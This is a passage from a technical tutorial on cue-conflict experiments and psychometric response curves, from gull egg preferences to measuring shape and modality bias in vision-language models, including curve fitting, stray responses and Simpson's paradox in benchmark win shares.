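The choice tests were part of a very long project. The Groningen group of Baerends and Rudolf Drent worked on herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, according to Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*. Delius (1984), in a review of Baerends and Drent's *The Herring Gull and its Egg. Part II*, summarises what they found. Gulls preferred green dummies, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red, although brown resembled the commonest colour of their own eggs. They also preferred dark speckles on a light background, and many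 small speckles to a few large ones. (A popular account by the University of Groningen, *Baerends' eggs*, says instead that gulls cared little about colour or dots.)

When dummy eggs differed in size, shape, colour and speckling at once, the effects of these features seemed to add together. Gulls clearly preferred a green, densely speckled dummy, one and a half times the normal size, to a real egg.

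Gulls became more likely to retrieve dummy eggs as the dummies grew from half to twice the normal length, but they also had a weaker tendency to prefer the normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of very large eggs. Titration works best with a dose whose effect never reverses, because otherwise there may be two balancing doses or none. Gulls that had incubated a peculiar dummy later preferred to retrieve dummies like it, unless this went against a strong existing preference, so the tests could change the preferences they were measuring.

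Experimenters also need a rule for choosing the next test. The group chose each comparison based on the bird's earlier choices, and described this as "playing chess with the gulls". Delius accepted that this approach might work better than mass screening, but found the rules too unclear to replicate easily and thought the test records showed many arbitrary decisions. A rule fixed in advance, like the one in the numbered steps, avoids this problem.

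### Controls

All of these designs need trials that show each cue alone. If an observer can't identify an elephant from its skin alone, then failing to follow the skin cue in a conflict doesn't show which cue the observer prefers.

A design that varies cue strength also needs trials in which both cues agree, with images made by the same procedure and at the same cue strengths. Style transfer leaves artefacts, so a network may fail on a stylised image because the image doesn't look like a photograph. If performance also collapses on a cat outline filled with cat fur, the conflict isn't the cause. The 80 same-category images that Geirhos and colleagues excluded could have served as this control.

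*Nested corruption* means that each stronger dose removes everything the weaker dose removed, and more. If an experimenter weakens a text by replacing a random 20% of its words, and then makes a separate random selection for the 40% dose, a crucial word may disappear at the lower dose and survive at the higher one. The response curve will then fluctuate for reasons unrelated to dose. To prevent this, the experimenter can put the words in one random order and replace them from the top of the list at every dose. Gaussian blur is already nested, because blurring an image by 2 pixels and then by about 2.2 more is the same as blurring the original by 3. For visual noise, the experimenter can generate one pattern per image and change only its contrast.

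Finally, observers need to be able to give an answer that matches neither cue. The shape-bias score leaves such answers out, and their number changes with cue strength. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers follow one of the cues when both are strong, but only 20 of 100 do when both are weak. A win share of 60% then has a standard error of about 5 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second. The corner of a grid where both cues are weak may therefore have the least reliable data, although a failure to add is easiest to detect there. Forcing observers to choose between the two cues replaces the "neither" answers with guesses, which pull the win share towards 50% if they are random, or towards whichever answer the observer favours when guessing.

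A third answer can also combine the two cues' answers. When Massaro let people freely report what they heard, they often answered "bda" to a voice saying "da" paired with a face saying "ba". If they could only have chosen "ba" or "da", they would have appeared to follow one cue and reject the other.

### When the rival stays in the room

Removing a cue completely is often hard, so experimenters sometimes hold it constant instead and treat the result as a single-cue measurement. In *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, Scarfe (2022) explains why this is a mistake.

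Imagine that a person sees two objects one after the other and says which is larger. Cue A indicates that the second is 10 millimetres larger. A second cue, which the experimenter has left constant, indicates no change. If the person averages the cues and gives A a share of 0.2, the combined difference is

0.2 × 10 mm + 0.8 × 0 mm = 2 mm.

(These shares sum to 1, unlike wA and wB in the log-odds model.) The experimenter plots the answer against a difference of 10 millimetres, although the person was judging a difference of 2 millimetres. The response curve is therefore too shallow, which makes cue A look noisier than it is. Scarfe calculates that the estimated standard deviation of the noise is the true value divided by A's share, so with a share of 0.2, a true value of 1 is estimated as 5.

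The error compounds when an experimenter measures both cues this way. In the standard averaging model, each cue's share is proportional to its *reliability*, which is 1 divided by the square of its noise. Dividing the noise by the share therefore gives a number proportional to the noise cubed. If cue A has a third of the noise of cue B, the measured noise ratio is 1/27 instead of 1/3, which would give A a share of more than 99.8% instead of the correct 90%. Scarfe names published studies that measured cues this way and concludes that their data can't properly test the averaging model without a correction.

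The exact size of the error is open to question. Scarfe's calculation leaves the noise of cue A unchanged when the rival cue is added, but averaging two independent cues also reduces the noise of the combined estimate. With that reduction included, the measured ratio is the square of the true one, so 1/3 appears as 1/9. This distortion is smaller than Scarfe calculated, but it still makes the better cue look far more dominant than it is.

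One-sided degradation has the same limitation. Under the additive log-odds model, a constant rival shifts the response curve sideways without changing its slope. Under averaging, the rival also flattens the curve. The slope of a one-sided series therefore shows how strongly a cue influences responses when that particular rival is present, and trials without the rival are needed to measure the cue's influence alone. Comparing the two slopes would show whether the rival had flattened the curve.

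Completely removing a cue can be difficult in experiments on machines too. A silhouette replaces an animal's fur with a uniform black surface, and a vision-language model given a grey square instead of a photograph still receives an image. Researchers can partly guard against this problem by replacing the cue in several ways and checking that the results agree.

### How much data is enough

A design that can identify the unknowns in principle may still fail to do so with a realistic number of trials. Scarfe simulated hundreds of thousands of experiments on observers who averaged two cues to size, weighting each by its reliability, and measured how often the data would rule out the possibility that observers used only the more reliable cue. With four observers, about 150 trials per response curve and one cue twice as noisy as the other, the chance was roughly 25%. It rose with more trials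 and fell steeply as the cues became less equal in reliability, because averaging in a very noisy cue hardly changes the estimate. The simulated observers never lost concentration or pressed the wrong key, so real experiments probably do worse.

However many trials there are, the average answer cannot distinguish an observer who blends both cues on every trial from one who uses a single cue at a time, picking each with a probability equal to its weight in the blend. The spread of the answers can distinguish them. If two equally noisy cues indicate the same size, blending reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √2, while switching leaves it unchanged. When an image combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, a choice between "cat" and "elephant" allows no intermediate answer, so an observer who picks "cat" on 70% of trials could be weighing both cues every time or ignoring the skin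 on 70% of trials.

A high correlation between predicted and observed results doesn't show that a model is correct. Scarfe plotted simulated data against the predictions of the correct model and of the wrong one. The two distributions of R², a standard measure of how closely points follow a fitted line, overlapped by more than half in almost every condition. R² measures only the fit of the line, so predictions can be wrong by a constant amount, or even run in the opposite direction to the data, and still give an R² close to 1. It is safer to simulate the planned experiment under each rival model beforehand and choose cue strengths at which the models' predictions differ.

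## How to read a response curve

All of these designs produce a percentage for each mix: how often the observer followed cue A. When an experimenter plots the percentages against the dose, they form a *response curve*, which psychologists call a psychometric function. The curve usually looks like a stretched S. Its main parts are:

- the *balance point*, the dose at which the observer follows both cues equally often
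- the *slope*, the rate at which the log-odds of following A rise with the dose
- the *floor*, the level at which the curve flattens out when A is weak
- the *ceiling*, the level at which it flattens out when A is strong

In a one-sided series, for example, a cat's outline (A) gets clearer while the elephant skin (B) stays at full strength. A floor of zero means that a faint enough outline produces no "cat" answers. A ceiling of 100% means that a clear enough outline produces only "cat" answers. If the curve flattens out at 85%, something still produces "elephant" answers on 15% of trials, however clear the outline. If the curve is still climbing at the clearest outline tested, the ceiling hasn't been measured, because an even clearer outline might have produced more "cat" answers.

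The balance point and the slope can vary independently. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, showed vision-language models two circles, one above the other, and asked which was larger. The response curve has a balance point and a slope, as in a cue-conflict experiment, although the cues here don't conflict. Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, tended to avoid the answer "below". Qwen gave both answers equally often when the lower circle's radius was about 6% larger than the upper one's, and Gemma did so when it was about 7% larger. These balance points were close, but Qwen's curve was more than twice as steep as Gemma's. For two equal circles, the fitted curves put "below" at about 12% of answers for Qwen and 27% for Gemma, so a test with only equal circles would make Qwen look much more biased.

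The meaning of the balance point also depends on the horizontal axis. In *Combining cues to judge distance and direction in an immersive virtual reality environment* (Scarfe and Glennerster, 2021), nine people looked at a red ball in a simulated room, walked 1.8 metres, and judged whether a second ball lay to the left or right of the first one's direction. On some trials the room had meanwhile grown or shrunk around them, though none reported noticing. The bricks and tiles then indicated a different direction for the first ball than the distance walked did. If an experimenter plots "right" answers against the second ball's direction, the balance point is the direction in which the person remembers the first ball, and it can lie anywhere between the two indicated directions. If the horizontal axis is cue strength, the balance point is instead the strength at which one cue matches the other.

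### The fitting formula

Chance variation makes raw percentages jump about, so experimenters usually fit a smooth curve to them. The standard form, in the notation of Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function I* (2001), is

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x).

- x is the dose or mix.
- ψ(x) is the probability of following A at x.
- F(x) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A common choice is the logistic function, F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α))), where α is the midpoint and β is the slope in log-odds per unit of x.
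- γ is the floor.
- λ is the distance between the ceiling and 1, so the ceiling is 1 − λ.

The formula describes an observer who sometimes gives a *stray response*, one unrelated to the stimulus, perhaps because they blinked or pressed the wrong key. Stray responses happen to follow A on a fraction γ of all trials and B on a fraction λ. On the remaining trials, the observer follows A with probability F(x).

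In many perception experiments, the floor is known in advance. For example, people who guess which of two displays contained a faint pattern will be right about 50% of the time. In a cue conflict, the floor isn't known in advance, so the experimenter has to estimate both γ and λ.

### A worked fit

Suppose that, on a morph from 0 (only B) to 1 (only A), an observer follows A on 27% of trials at a mix of 0.4 and on 73% at 0.6. With no stray responses, F equals these percentages, and their log-odds are

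ln(0.27 / 0.73) = −0.99 and ln(0.73 / 0.27) = +0.99.

The log-odds rise by 1.99 over 0.2 units of mix, which gives a slope of about 10 per unit. They pass through zero halfway between the two mixes, so the balance point is 0.5.

Now suppose that 5% of all trials are stray responses to A and another 5% are stray responses to B. Rearranging the formula gives F(x) = (ψ(x) − 0.05) / 0.90, which is 24.4% at 0.4 and 75.6% at 0.6. The slope rises to about 11.3, because the stray responses had made the observer look less sensitive to the mix than they were. The midpoint stays at 0.5, because equal numbers of stray responses go to each cue. If instead all the stray responses go to A, the midpoint moves:

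| Stray responses to A (γ) | Stray responses to B (λ) | Slope of F | Midpoint of F | Predicted share for A at mix 0 | Predicted share for A at mix 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 9.9 | 0.50 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 11.3 | 0.50 | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 0% | 11.5 | 0.53 | 10.2% | 99.6% |

In the last row, the whole curve crosses 50% at about 0.51, although F's midpoint is 0.53. The crossing describes the observer's behavior including stray responses, which the midpoint leaves out. Experimenters need to state which of the two they report as the balance point.

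All three rows fit the two observed percentages perfectly, so more trials at 0.4 and 0.6 cannot distinguish them. Trials near the ends of the morph could tell them apart because their predictions differ there by several percentage points.

### How one stray response can halve a slope

Many experimenters set λ to zero and assume that a strong enough cue always wins. Wichmann and Hill show that this can badly distort the fitted slope, using an example from a visual detection task. An observer works through six blocks of trials at increasing stimulus strengths and makes no errors in the first 49 trials of the strongest block. On the 50th, the observer blinks and guesses wrong. If λ is fixed at zero, that one error lowers the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the fit can adjust λ, the slope hardly changes, at 1.062.

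This happens because the usual fitting method, *maximum likelihood*, picks the curve that makes the observed responses most probable. Before the blink, the best curve put the chance of an error at the strongest stimulus below one in a trillion. An error there makes the observed responses almost impossible under that curve. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, the method can make the error more likely only by flattening the whole curve.

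Wichmann and Hill simulated observers with stray rates (λ) of up to 5%. Fixing λ at zero underestimated the slope by as much as 30%. Extra trials didn't correct this, and they narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong value until the true value often lay outside it. Wichmann and Hill recommend letting λ vary between 0 and 0.06, and suggest encouraging or possibly replacing an observer with a higher rate.

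That upper limit makes sense for trained observers who judge faint patterns, but it could hide the main result of a cue conflict. A ceiling of 85% may mean that observers go by the elephant skin on some images, however clear the outline is. The fitted λ is also a poor estimate of how often an observer gives stray responses, since these are rare and most occur where they are hard to tell from ordinary errors. A better check uses trials in which both cues agree. If an observer makes errors on 3% of those trials but answers "elephant" on 15% of conflict trials with the clearest outline, inattention can't explain most of the 15%.

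### Why the curve is S-shaped

The usual explanation for the S shape is noise. If an observer's impression of the evidence varies around its true value, with small errors common and large ones rare, the chance that it favours A rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the evidence for A strengthens. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, derives the same shape without modelling the noise, by assuming that telling similar stimuli apart takes effort.

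Zhang's observer chooses between two actions. As the stimulus t goes from 0 to 1, the payoff advantage of the second action, u(t), changes from negative to positive. The observer may adopt any response curve p(t), but pays a cost proportional to

∫ p′(t)² / [p(t)(1 − p(t))] dt,

where p′(t) is the steepness of the curve at t. Abrupt changes between neighbouring stimuli are therefore expensive, and the observer picks the curve with the highest expected payoff after costs. Replacing p with (1 + sin w)/2 simplifies the cost to the integral of w′(t)². With the constant of proportionality set to 1, the best curve satisfies

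w″(t) = −¼ u(t) cos w(t), with w′ = 0 at both ends.

Zhang compares w to the angle of a pendulum without gravity. The pendulum starts at rest, speeds up while u is negative, and slows to a stop after u turns positive. It moves fastest in the middle, so the response curve is steep there and flat at the ends. The proof that the curve is S-shaped requires that all stimuli are equally likely, that u never falls as t rises, and that the observer does better by distinguishing the stimuli than by always choosing the same action.

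Under these conditions, the best curve never reaches 0 or 1. Zhang simulated 100 choices at each of 19 stimulus levels and fitted the standard formula. When the reward for a correct answer rose from 20 to 160 units, the fitted floor fell from 21% to 1% and the slope roughly doubled, from 7.8 to 15.8. The balance point stayed at 0.5. The simulation included no blinks or wrong key presses, so even a large γ or λ need not come from stray responses.

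This derivation concerns an observer who chooses how much effort to put in. A network with fixed weights does not make that choice when it classifies an image, but its response curves can still be S-shaped because they average over different images. An S-shaped curve alone is therefore weak evidence about how an observer decides.

### Why the middle is the most informative part

In 1980, the psychologist William Ganong showed how much the visible effect of a cue depends on the strength of its rival. He made series of sounds that ran from "d" to "t" and put them before endings that formed a word with only one of the two, such as "-ash" ("dash" but not "tash") and "-ask" ("task" but not "dask"). Listeners heard an ambiguous sound as "d" more often before "-ash" and as "t" more often before "-ask". Word knowledge shifted the boundary between the two sounds but rarely changed what people heard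 when the sound was clear. Researchers call this shift the *Ganong effect*.

The logistic function predicts this pattern if word knowledge adds the same amount of log-odds, say 1 unit in favour of "d", at every step of the series. Where the sound alone gives 50% "d" answers, word knowledge raises the share to 73%. Where the sound alone gives 98.2%, the share rises only to 99.3%, so an experimenter who used only clear sounds could easily conclude that word knowledge has no influence.

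The ends of the curve are also an inefficient place to measure the shift. The information each trial gives about the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.018 at 98.2%. An experimenter would need about 14 times as many trials at 98.2% as at 50% to estimate the log-odds equally precisely.

A boundary can shift without the listener becoming better at hearing the difference. In Kingston's *Lexical Knowledge Does Not Improve Discriminability*, word knowledge biased how listeners categorised sounds and moved the places in the series where neighbouring sounds were easiest to tell apart, but it did not make the series as a whole easier to discriminate. Theories of speech perception disagree about whether word knowledge changes how listeners evaluate a sound or only what they decide to call it. The lack of an overall gain seems easier to reconcile with an effect on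 the decision.

### Where a deterministic network's variability comes from

A person may call the same image "cat" on one trial and "elephant" on the next. But a network that always outputs its most probable answer gives the same answer to the same image every time, so repeating a trial provides no new information. To get a percentage other than 0 or 100, the experimenter has to introduce variation in some other way.

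In one task, Kumaran and colleagues showed models two patches of visual noise and asked which had higher contrast. For each difference in contrast, they generated many images, each with new random noise. The percentage at a given strength is the share of those images on which the model gives a certain answer.

Another method is to sample the model's outputs. A language model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a *logit*, and picks an answer at random according to probabilities calculated from the logits. A setting called the *temperature*, T, controls how random the choice is. For answers A and B,

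log-odds of A over B = (logit of A − logit of B) / T.

Doubling the sampling temperature halves the slope of the response curve and leaves the balance point unchanged. Readers can therefore interpret a slope from sampled answers only if the experimenter also reports the temperature.

Instead of recording a choice, the experimenter can also read the difference between the two logits, which gives the log-odds at T = 1. One reading per image is enough, and it is as informative at a choice probability of 99.9% as at 50%, so the ends of the curve don't need extra trials. The timing of the reading matters for models that reason at length before answering, because the difference becomes extreme once the model has stated its answer. For Gemini Flash 3, Kumaran and colleagues cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and asked for an answer then.

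They also tested whether the logit difference behaves like a measure of evidence. Among images of similar difficulty, models were more often right when the difference was larger. As the stimuli became clearer, the difference grew on correct trials and usually shrank on errors. This would be expected if a single noisy quantity determined both the choice and the size of the difference, since errors on clear stimuli should then involve only small differences. The pattern held in almost every combination of model and simple visual task. In questions about blurred scenes with many objects, larger differences still went with correct answers, but the difference did not shrink on errors as the images became clearer. None of these tasks set two cues against each other, so the evidence that logit differences work as a scale for cue conflicts is indirect.

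### When abrupt switches average to a smooth curve

The observer who follows A on 27% of trials at a mix of 0.4 and on 73% at 0.6 could be a deterministic network that, on each image, switches abruptly from B to A at one particular mix. If it is tested on 100 images and switches before 0.4 on 27 of them, between 0.4 and 0.6 on 46, and after 0.6 on 27, its average response curve passes through the same two points.

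If each image switches abruptly from one cue to the other, the height of the average curve at any mix is the share of images that have switched by that point. If the switching points follow a logistic distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.18, the average is a logistic curve with a slope of 10. A network whose log-odds rise gradually and identically on every image would produce the same curve if its answers were sampled. A shallow average slope therefore doesn't prove that responses to individual images are graded.

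Each model in Kumaran and colleagues' study gives one fixed answer to each image and question, so the width of the curves comes from differences between trials of equal nominal cue strength. Adding more random variation to the images would probably have flattened the curves without any change in the models.

In an example without images from the same study, the researchers asked Qwen which of two cities had the larger population, for 50,000 pairs, and used the ratio of the true populations as the dose. The curve was very shallow and accuracy was only 61.8%, but the average logit difference rose steadily with the population ratio. The model's recall of individual cities' populations varied so much that the true ratio predicted any single choice poorly.

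If images differ in their switching points and each also has a gradual curve of its own, both sources widen the average. For bell-curve noise and bell-curve switching points,

(width of average)² = (width of one image's curve)² + (spread of switching points)²,

where each term is a standard deviation. With a width of 0.05 for each image and a spread of 0.12 between images, the average has a width of 0.13. It is 2.6 times as wide as any single image's curve.

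Averaging can also obscure a ceiling. A level of 85% could mean that the outline wins 85% of the time on every image, or that it always wins on 85 of 100 images and never on the other 15. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can use the same images at every dose and plot a separate curve for each image. A deterministic network needs only one pass per image and dose, but people must see each image repeatedly and may come to remember it. Differences between people flatten a group average in the same way, so each person needs a separate fit.

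### Choosing levels and measuring uncertainty

The experimenter can first test a few widely spaced doses to find roughly where the balance point lies, then concentrate the trials on the steep part of the curve and add some at each end to measure the floor and ceiling. Kumaran and colleagues used a similar method with shapes that changed from a square to a circle. They first located each model's boundary (0.73 of the way to a circle for Qwen and 0.38 for Gemma 3), then sampled densely around it. Levels chosen for one model would have missed the steep part of the other's curve.

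Experiments on people typically use 4 to 10 levels with 20 to 100 trials at each, according to Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function II*. That is too little data for the standard formulas for confidence intervals, which assume large samples. They recommend a *bootstrap* instead:

1. Fit a curve to the data.
2. Use the fitted curve to simulate a new experiment with the same doses and numbers of trials.
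3. Fit a curve to the simulated data and record its balance point and slope.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

Dose placement strongly affects the width of the interval. Doses near the ceiling improve the slope estimate but make a fit with λ fixed at zero more vulnerable to stray responses. In the simulations with λ free to vary, 120 total trials were too few for reliable estimates under some placements, while 480 gave essentially unbiased estimates.

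This bootstrap treats every response as independent, but 800 responses to the same 100 images at eight doses are not, because an unusually vivid skin makes an elephant response more likely at every dose. The experimenter should then resample whole images, with all their responses, rather than single trials. Even a correct interval covers only the kind of variation included in the experiment. Qwen's balance point for the two circles had a 95% interval of 0.077 to 0.082 on a logarithmic scale of relative size, but this narrow interval doesn't show where the balance point would be with squares or a differently worded question.

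### Answers that match neither cue

Leaving "neither" answers out of the win share can change the response curve. When Kumaran and colleagues let Qwen withdraw its answers in the contrast task, it did so on 87.7% of trials, mostly those with a small logit difference. The instructions told it to withdraw an answer unless it thought the answer had a 60% chance of being right, but 91.2% of the withdrawn answers were correct. In pilot tests, Qwen kept nearly every answer under more permissive instructions and withdrew nearly all under stricter ones. The number of missing answers can therefore depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

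A response curve becomes steeper if the model declines to answer when the evidence for the two cues is nearly balanced. Suppose that at one mix, the log-odds in favour of A are normally distributed across images, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A model that always answers follows A on 69% of images. If it declines whenever the log-odds lie between −1 and +1, it answers only 38% of images and follows A on 82% of those. At a mix where the mean is zero, the share stays at 50%, so the balance point doesn't move. It would move if the model declined more readily when the evidence favoured one cue than when it favoured the other. Uneven refusals can also distort an estimate of how the two cues interact.

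Counting "neither" answers as losses for A causes a different error. If an observer follows A on 40 trials, B on 40 and neither on 20, the cues are balanced, but A appears to win only 40% of the time. At strong doses of A, this also lowers the curve's ceiling and makes B seem to win trials on which the observer followed neither cue. Experimenters can avoid both problems by plotting the shares of A, B and "neither" answers separately at each dose, alongside the win share.

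## Why one fixed mix can name the wrong cue

Suppose an experimenter tests two invented models, M and N, on a morph whose setting m runs from 0 (all texture) to 1 (all shape). Their log-odds of choosing the shape are

M: 8(m − 0.55)

N: 2(m − 0.35).

The logistic function turns these into percentages:

| Mix m | M chooses shape | N chooses shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 57% |
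| 0.8 | 88% | 71% |

A benchmark with every image at m = 0.5 would label M texture-biased and N shape-biased. A benchmark with every image at m = 0.8 would label both shape-biased, M more strongly than N. Changing only m therefore switches M's label and reverses which model ranks as more shape-biased.

The ranking reverses because the slopes differ. In log-odds, both response curves are straight lines, and two straight lines with different slopes cross exactly once. With slopes s₁ and s₂ and balance points b₁ and b₂, they cross at

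m = (s₁b₁ − s₂b₂) / (s₁ − s₂).

The lines for M and N cross at a mix of about 0.62, where a benchmark would find no difference between the two models. If the slopes were equal, the lines would never cross, and the model that chose shape more often at one mix would do so at every mix. If the lines crossed outside the range from 0 to 1, no mix on the morph would reverse the ranking. A test at a single mix measures neither the slopes nor the balance points, so it can't show which case applies.

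### The win share is an average over strengths

The images in a real benchmark differ in how strongly they carry each cue, even if one procedure produced them all. One elephant skin comes out vivid and another faint. The win share is then the average of the model's response curve over whatever strengths the images happen to have:

win share = f₁·p(m₁) + f₂·p(m₂) + …

Here f₁ is the fraction of images with mix m₁, and p(m₁) is the probability that the model follows the shape at that mix. The win share alone is not enough to recover either the curve p, which describes the model, or the fractions, which describe the dataset.

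Suppose a benchmark contains only images at 0.3 and 0.8. If 80% of them are at 0.3, M scores 27% and N scores 52%. If 80% are at 0.8, M scores 73% and N scores 66%. Changing only the proportions of the two kinds of image reverses the models' ranking.

The shape-bias score also drops answers that match neither cue, so each mix counts in proportion to how often the model names either cue there. Suppose that half the images are at each mix, and that M names one of the two cues on 30% of images at 0.3 and 90% of images at 0.8. Its score is 69%, but it would be 50% if M named a cue equally often at both mixes. Two models with identical response curves can therefore get different scores on the same images.

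*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) shows how much the test images affect measured shape-bias scores. Style transfer spreads texture over the whole picture, so the researchers removed it from the background and left the object's shape intact. Shape-bias scores rose. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as the gain on the standard test set from training on stylised images.

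Researchers still often treat a win share as a preference. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) studies models that take text, images and audio, and calculates how often a model picks the answer each source supports. When all three conflict, it counts a rate above one third as a preference for that source. But one third is the right baseline only if the three sources are equally strong for the model being tested.

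Choosing sources that a model can use equally well doesn't fully solve this problem. The four vision-language models in *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) answered between 82% and 88% of questions correctly from either the image or the text alone. When the two conflicted, Qwen3 followed the image on 47% of questions and the text on 42%. The other three followed the text on 55% to 57% and the image on 30% to 33%. As the researchers degraded the images, Qwen3's image-only accuracy fell gradually, but its preference switched from image to text much more sharply. Qwen3 favoured clean images by only five points, so it was probably close to following both sources equally often. A benchmark with slightly worse images could have labelled it text-following like the others.

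### Winners that change with the dataset

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) object that most benchmarks of this kind use only clean images and clean text. Such a benchmark can show that a model chose the text's answer, say, 80% of the time, but not how the choice depends on the strength of the evidence. They tested four models on scanned documents, photographs and real-world scenes, each paired with a passage that supported a different answer. With clean inputs, Qwen3.5-4B favoured the image on documents and the text on scenes.

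The researchers measured how far each source alone moved the log-odds between the two answers, compared with the question on its own. For every model on every dataset, clean text moved the log-odds 1.4 to 3.8 times as far as the clean image did. This is expected because the text states the answer, while the model has to find it in the image. For Qwen3.5, the ratio was 1.4 on documents, 2.0 on photographs and 2.9 on scenes.

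By their estimate, Qwen3.5 gave a unit of image evidence more weight than a unit of text evidence on all three datasets. The model still followed the text on scenes because the text provided almost three times as much evidence there, which more than made up for its lower weight. Someone who tested the model only on scenes could therefore wrongly conclude that it gives text more weight.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also relied more on images in one dataset (a gap of +9.75%) and more on text in another (−14.74%). LLaVA models relied more on text in both. These gaps alone can't show whether the strength of the evidence caused GPT-4o's reversal, because the datasets may differ in other ways.

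Varying cue strength within a dataset doesn't necessarily remove the disagreement between datasets. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) degraded either the image or the text through four levels, from clean to heavy, and left the other source clean. In their arithmetic tests, the image and the text contained different word problems. In their chart test, a chart and a written report supported different answers to the same question. They compared the two answers' average log-probabilities per token and measured how much the difference changed from the clean level to the heavy one.

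| Idefics3-8B | Median shift towards text when the image was degraded | Median shift towards image when the text was degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 0.75 | 4.84 |
| Charts and reports | 7.38 | 4.48 |

An experimenter might conclude that this model relies mostly on text after using only the arithmetic problems, or mostly on images after using only the charts. Five of the six models responded more to degraded text on the arithmetic tests, and all six responded more to degraded images on the charts. Two larger commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, also responded more to degraded images on the charts when the researchers scored their written answers.

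The levels share names but are not matched in strength, so heavy blur and noise may remove more or less usable information than heavy deletion and replacement of letters. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also calculated how far each model's preference shifted per unit of accuracy lost when it saw only the degraded source. The reversal remained, as it did when they replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables. This makes unequal degradation a less likely explanation, although each adjusted slope came from only three degraded levels and accuracy is a coarse measure of evidence. The arithmetic and chart tests also differ in task and in how directly each source gives the answer, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

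### Separating the model from the dataset

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two parts of the win share by plotting each model's choices against its own single-cue uncertainty. Their colour test has 400 groups, each with 14 images of increasing difficulty and three conflicting descriptions. The easiest image shows only one large shape. In the hardest, the target takes up 4% to 6% of the picture among 70 other shapes, 70% of which overlap it. One description states the colour plainly, another states it in a roundabout way, and the third gives it through another shape (the triangle has the same colour as the pentagon, which is blue).

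These levels are a poor horizontal axis because the steps are uneven. Between the fifth and sixth images, for example, the picture shrinks from 800 × 600 pixels to 224 × 224, the number of other shapes rises from four to seven, and overlaps appear for the first time. The researchers instead measured the entropy of the model's answer from the text alone, H(text), and from the image alone, H(image), and calculated

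relative uncertainty = 2 × [H(text) − H(image)] / [H(text) + H(image)].

The value ranges from −2 to +2. It is negative when the model is more certain of its answer from the text, positive when it is more certain from the image, and zero when the two entropies are equal.

The six models came from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families. Their overall win shares suggested that the LLaVA models followed the text and the Qwen models followed the image. Yet most of the models were more certain from the text than from the image on most items. Zhang and colleagues plotted each model's share of text answers against the uncertainty of the text relative to the image, and every curve fell steadily. The families differed in their balance points, where the curves crossed 50%. The Qwen models' balance points were negative, meaning that they followed the text half the time only when it was clearly easier than the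 image. The LLaVA models' balance points were near zero or above it.

The comparison between Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL shows how a win share can mislead. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often overall, but Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point and so leaned more towards the image at a given relative uncertainty. Qwen2-VL found the image easier than the text on more of the items, and this raised its overall share. Invented numbers show how both facts can be true:

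| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Follows image when the image is easier | 89% | 96% |
| Follows image when the text is easier | 8% | 23% |
| Items on which the image is easier | 70% | 30% |
| Follows image overall | 65% | 45% |

The second model follows the image more often in both kinds of case, but less often overall. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. It can happen even when both models get the same images and text, because the proportions in the third row depend on what is easy for each model.

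For their overall win shares, Zhang and colleagues used only items that the model answers correctly from either source alone. This filter doesn't equalise the evidence either, because correct answers can differ greatly in certainty. It also keeps a different set of items for each model, which can introduce a new difference between the averages.

The researchers also looked for signs of the balance point inside the models by reading off the leading answer at each layer and counting how often it switched between the text's colour and the image's. LLaVA-1.6-7B averaged 1.43 switches on items near its balance point and 0.71 on items further away. When the text described a different shape, so that the two sources no longer conflicted, switches were rare (0.35 on average for LLaVA-1.5-7B). A benchmark whose items lie near one model's balance point therefore tests that model where its answers are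 least settled, while another model's answers to the same items may be clear.

### What relative uncertainty leaves out

Because the formula divides by the total entropy, very different pairs of cues can get the same value. Entropies of 0.03 for text and 0.01 for the image give a relative uncertainty of +1, and so do entropies of 1.5 and 0.5. The colour test has six possible colours. If a model puts most of its probability on one colour and divides the rest equally among the other five, these entropies correspond roughly to the following probabilities:

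| Entropy (text, image) | Relative uncertainty | Top answer from text | Top answer from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0.01 | +1 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 1.5, 0.5 | +1 | 50% | 90% |

In the first row, the model gives its top colour a probability close to 1 from either source. In the second, that probability is fairly high from the image and much lower from the text. The log-odds of the top colour against any other single colour are higher for the image than for the text, by about 1.2 units in the first row and 2.2 in the second. If evidence adds in log-odds, the image should have a larger advantage in the second row, but the two rows are at the same point on the horizontal axis.

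Zhang and colleagues checked for this by splitting their items at the median total entropy and plotting the two halves separately. Both curves fell steadily, and the balance point was only slightly closer to zero in the high-entropy half. So the formula seems to be a reasonable approximation on this dataset. But if relative uncertainty captured everything that matters about strength, the two curves should have coincided. A median split is also a weak test, because each half still contains a wide range of entropies.

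The balance points varied much more between datasets. The researchers repeated the analysis on the shapes and materials of computer-generated objects, and on four tasks from another benchmark, covering colours, objects, attributes and positions. The curves fell in every case, and the researchers attribute the variation in balance points to each model's preference for a specific type of data. A balance point on this scale removes some of the dataset's influence that distorts a win share, but it is still a result for one kind of data. Such variation is hard to reconcile with a single stable preference.

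### Testing each cue alone

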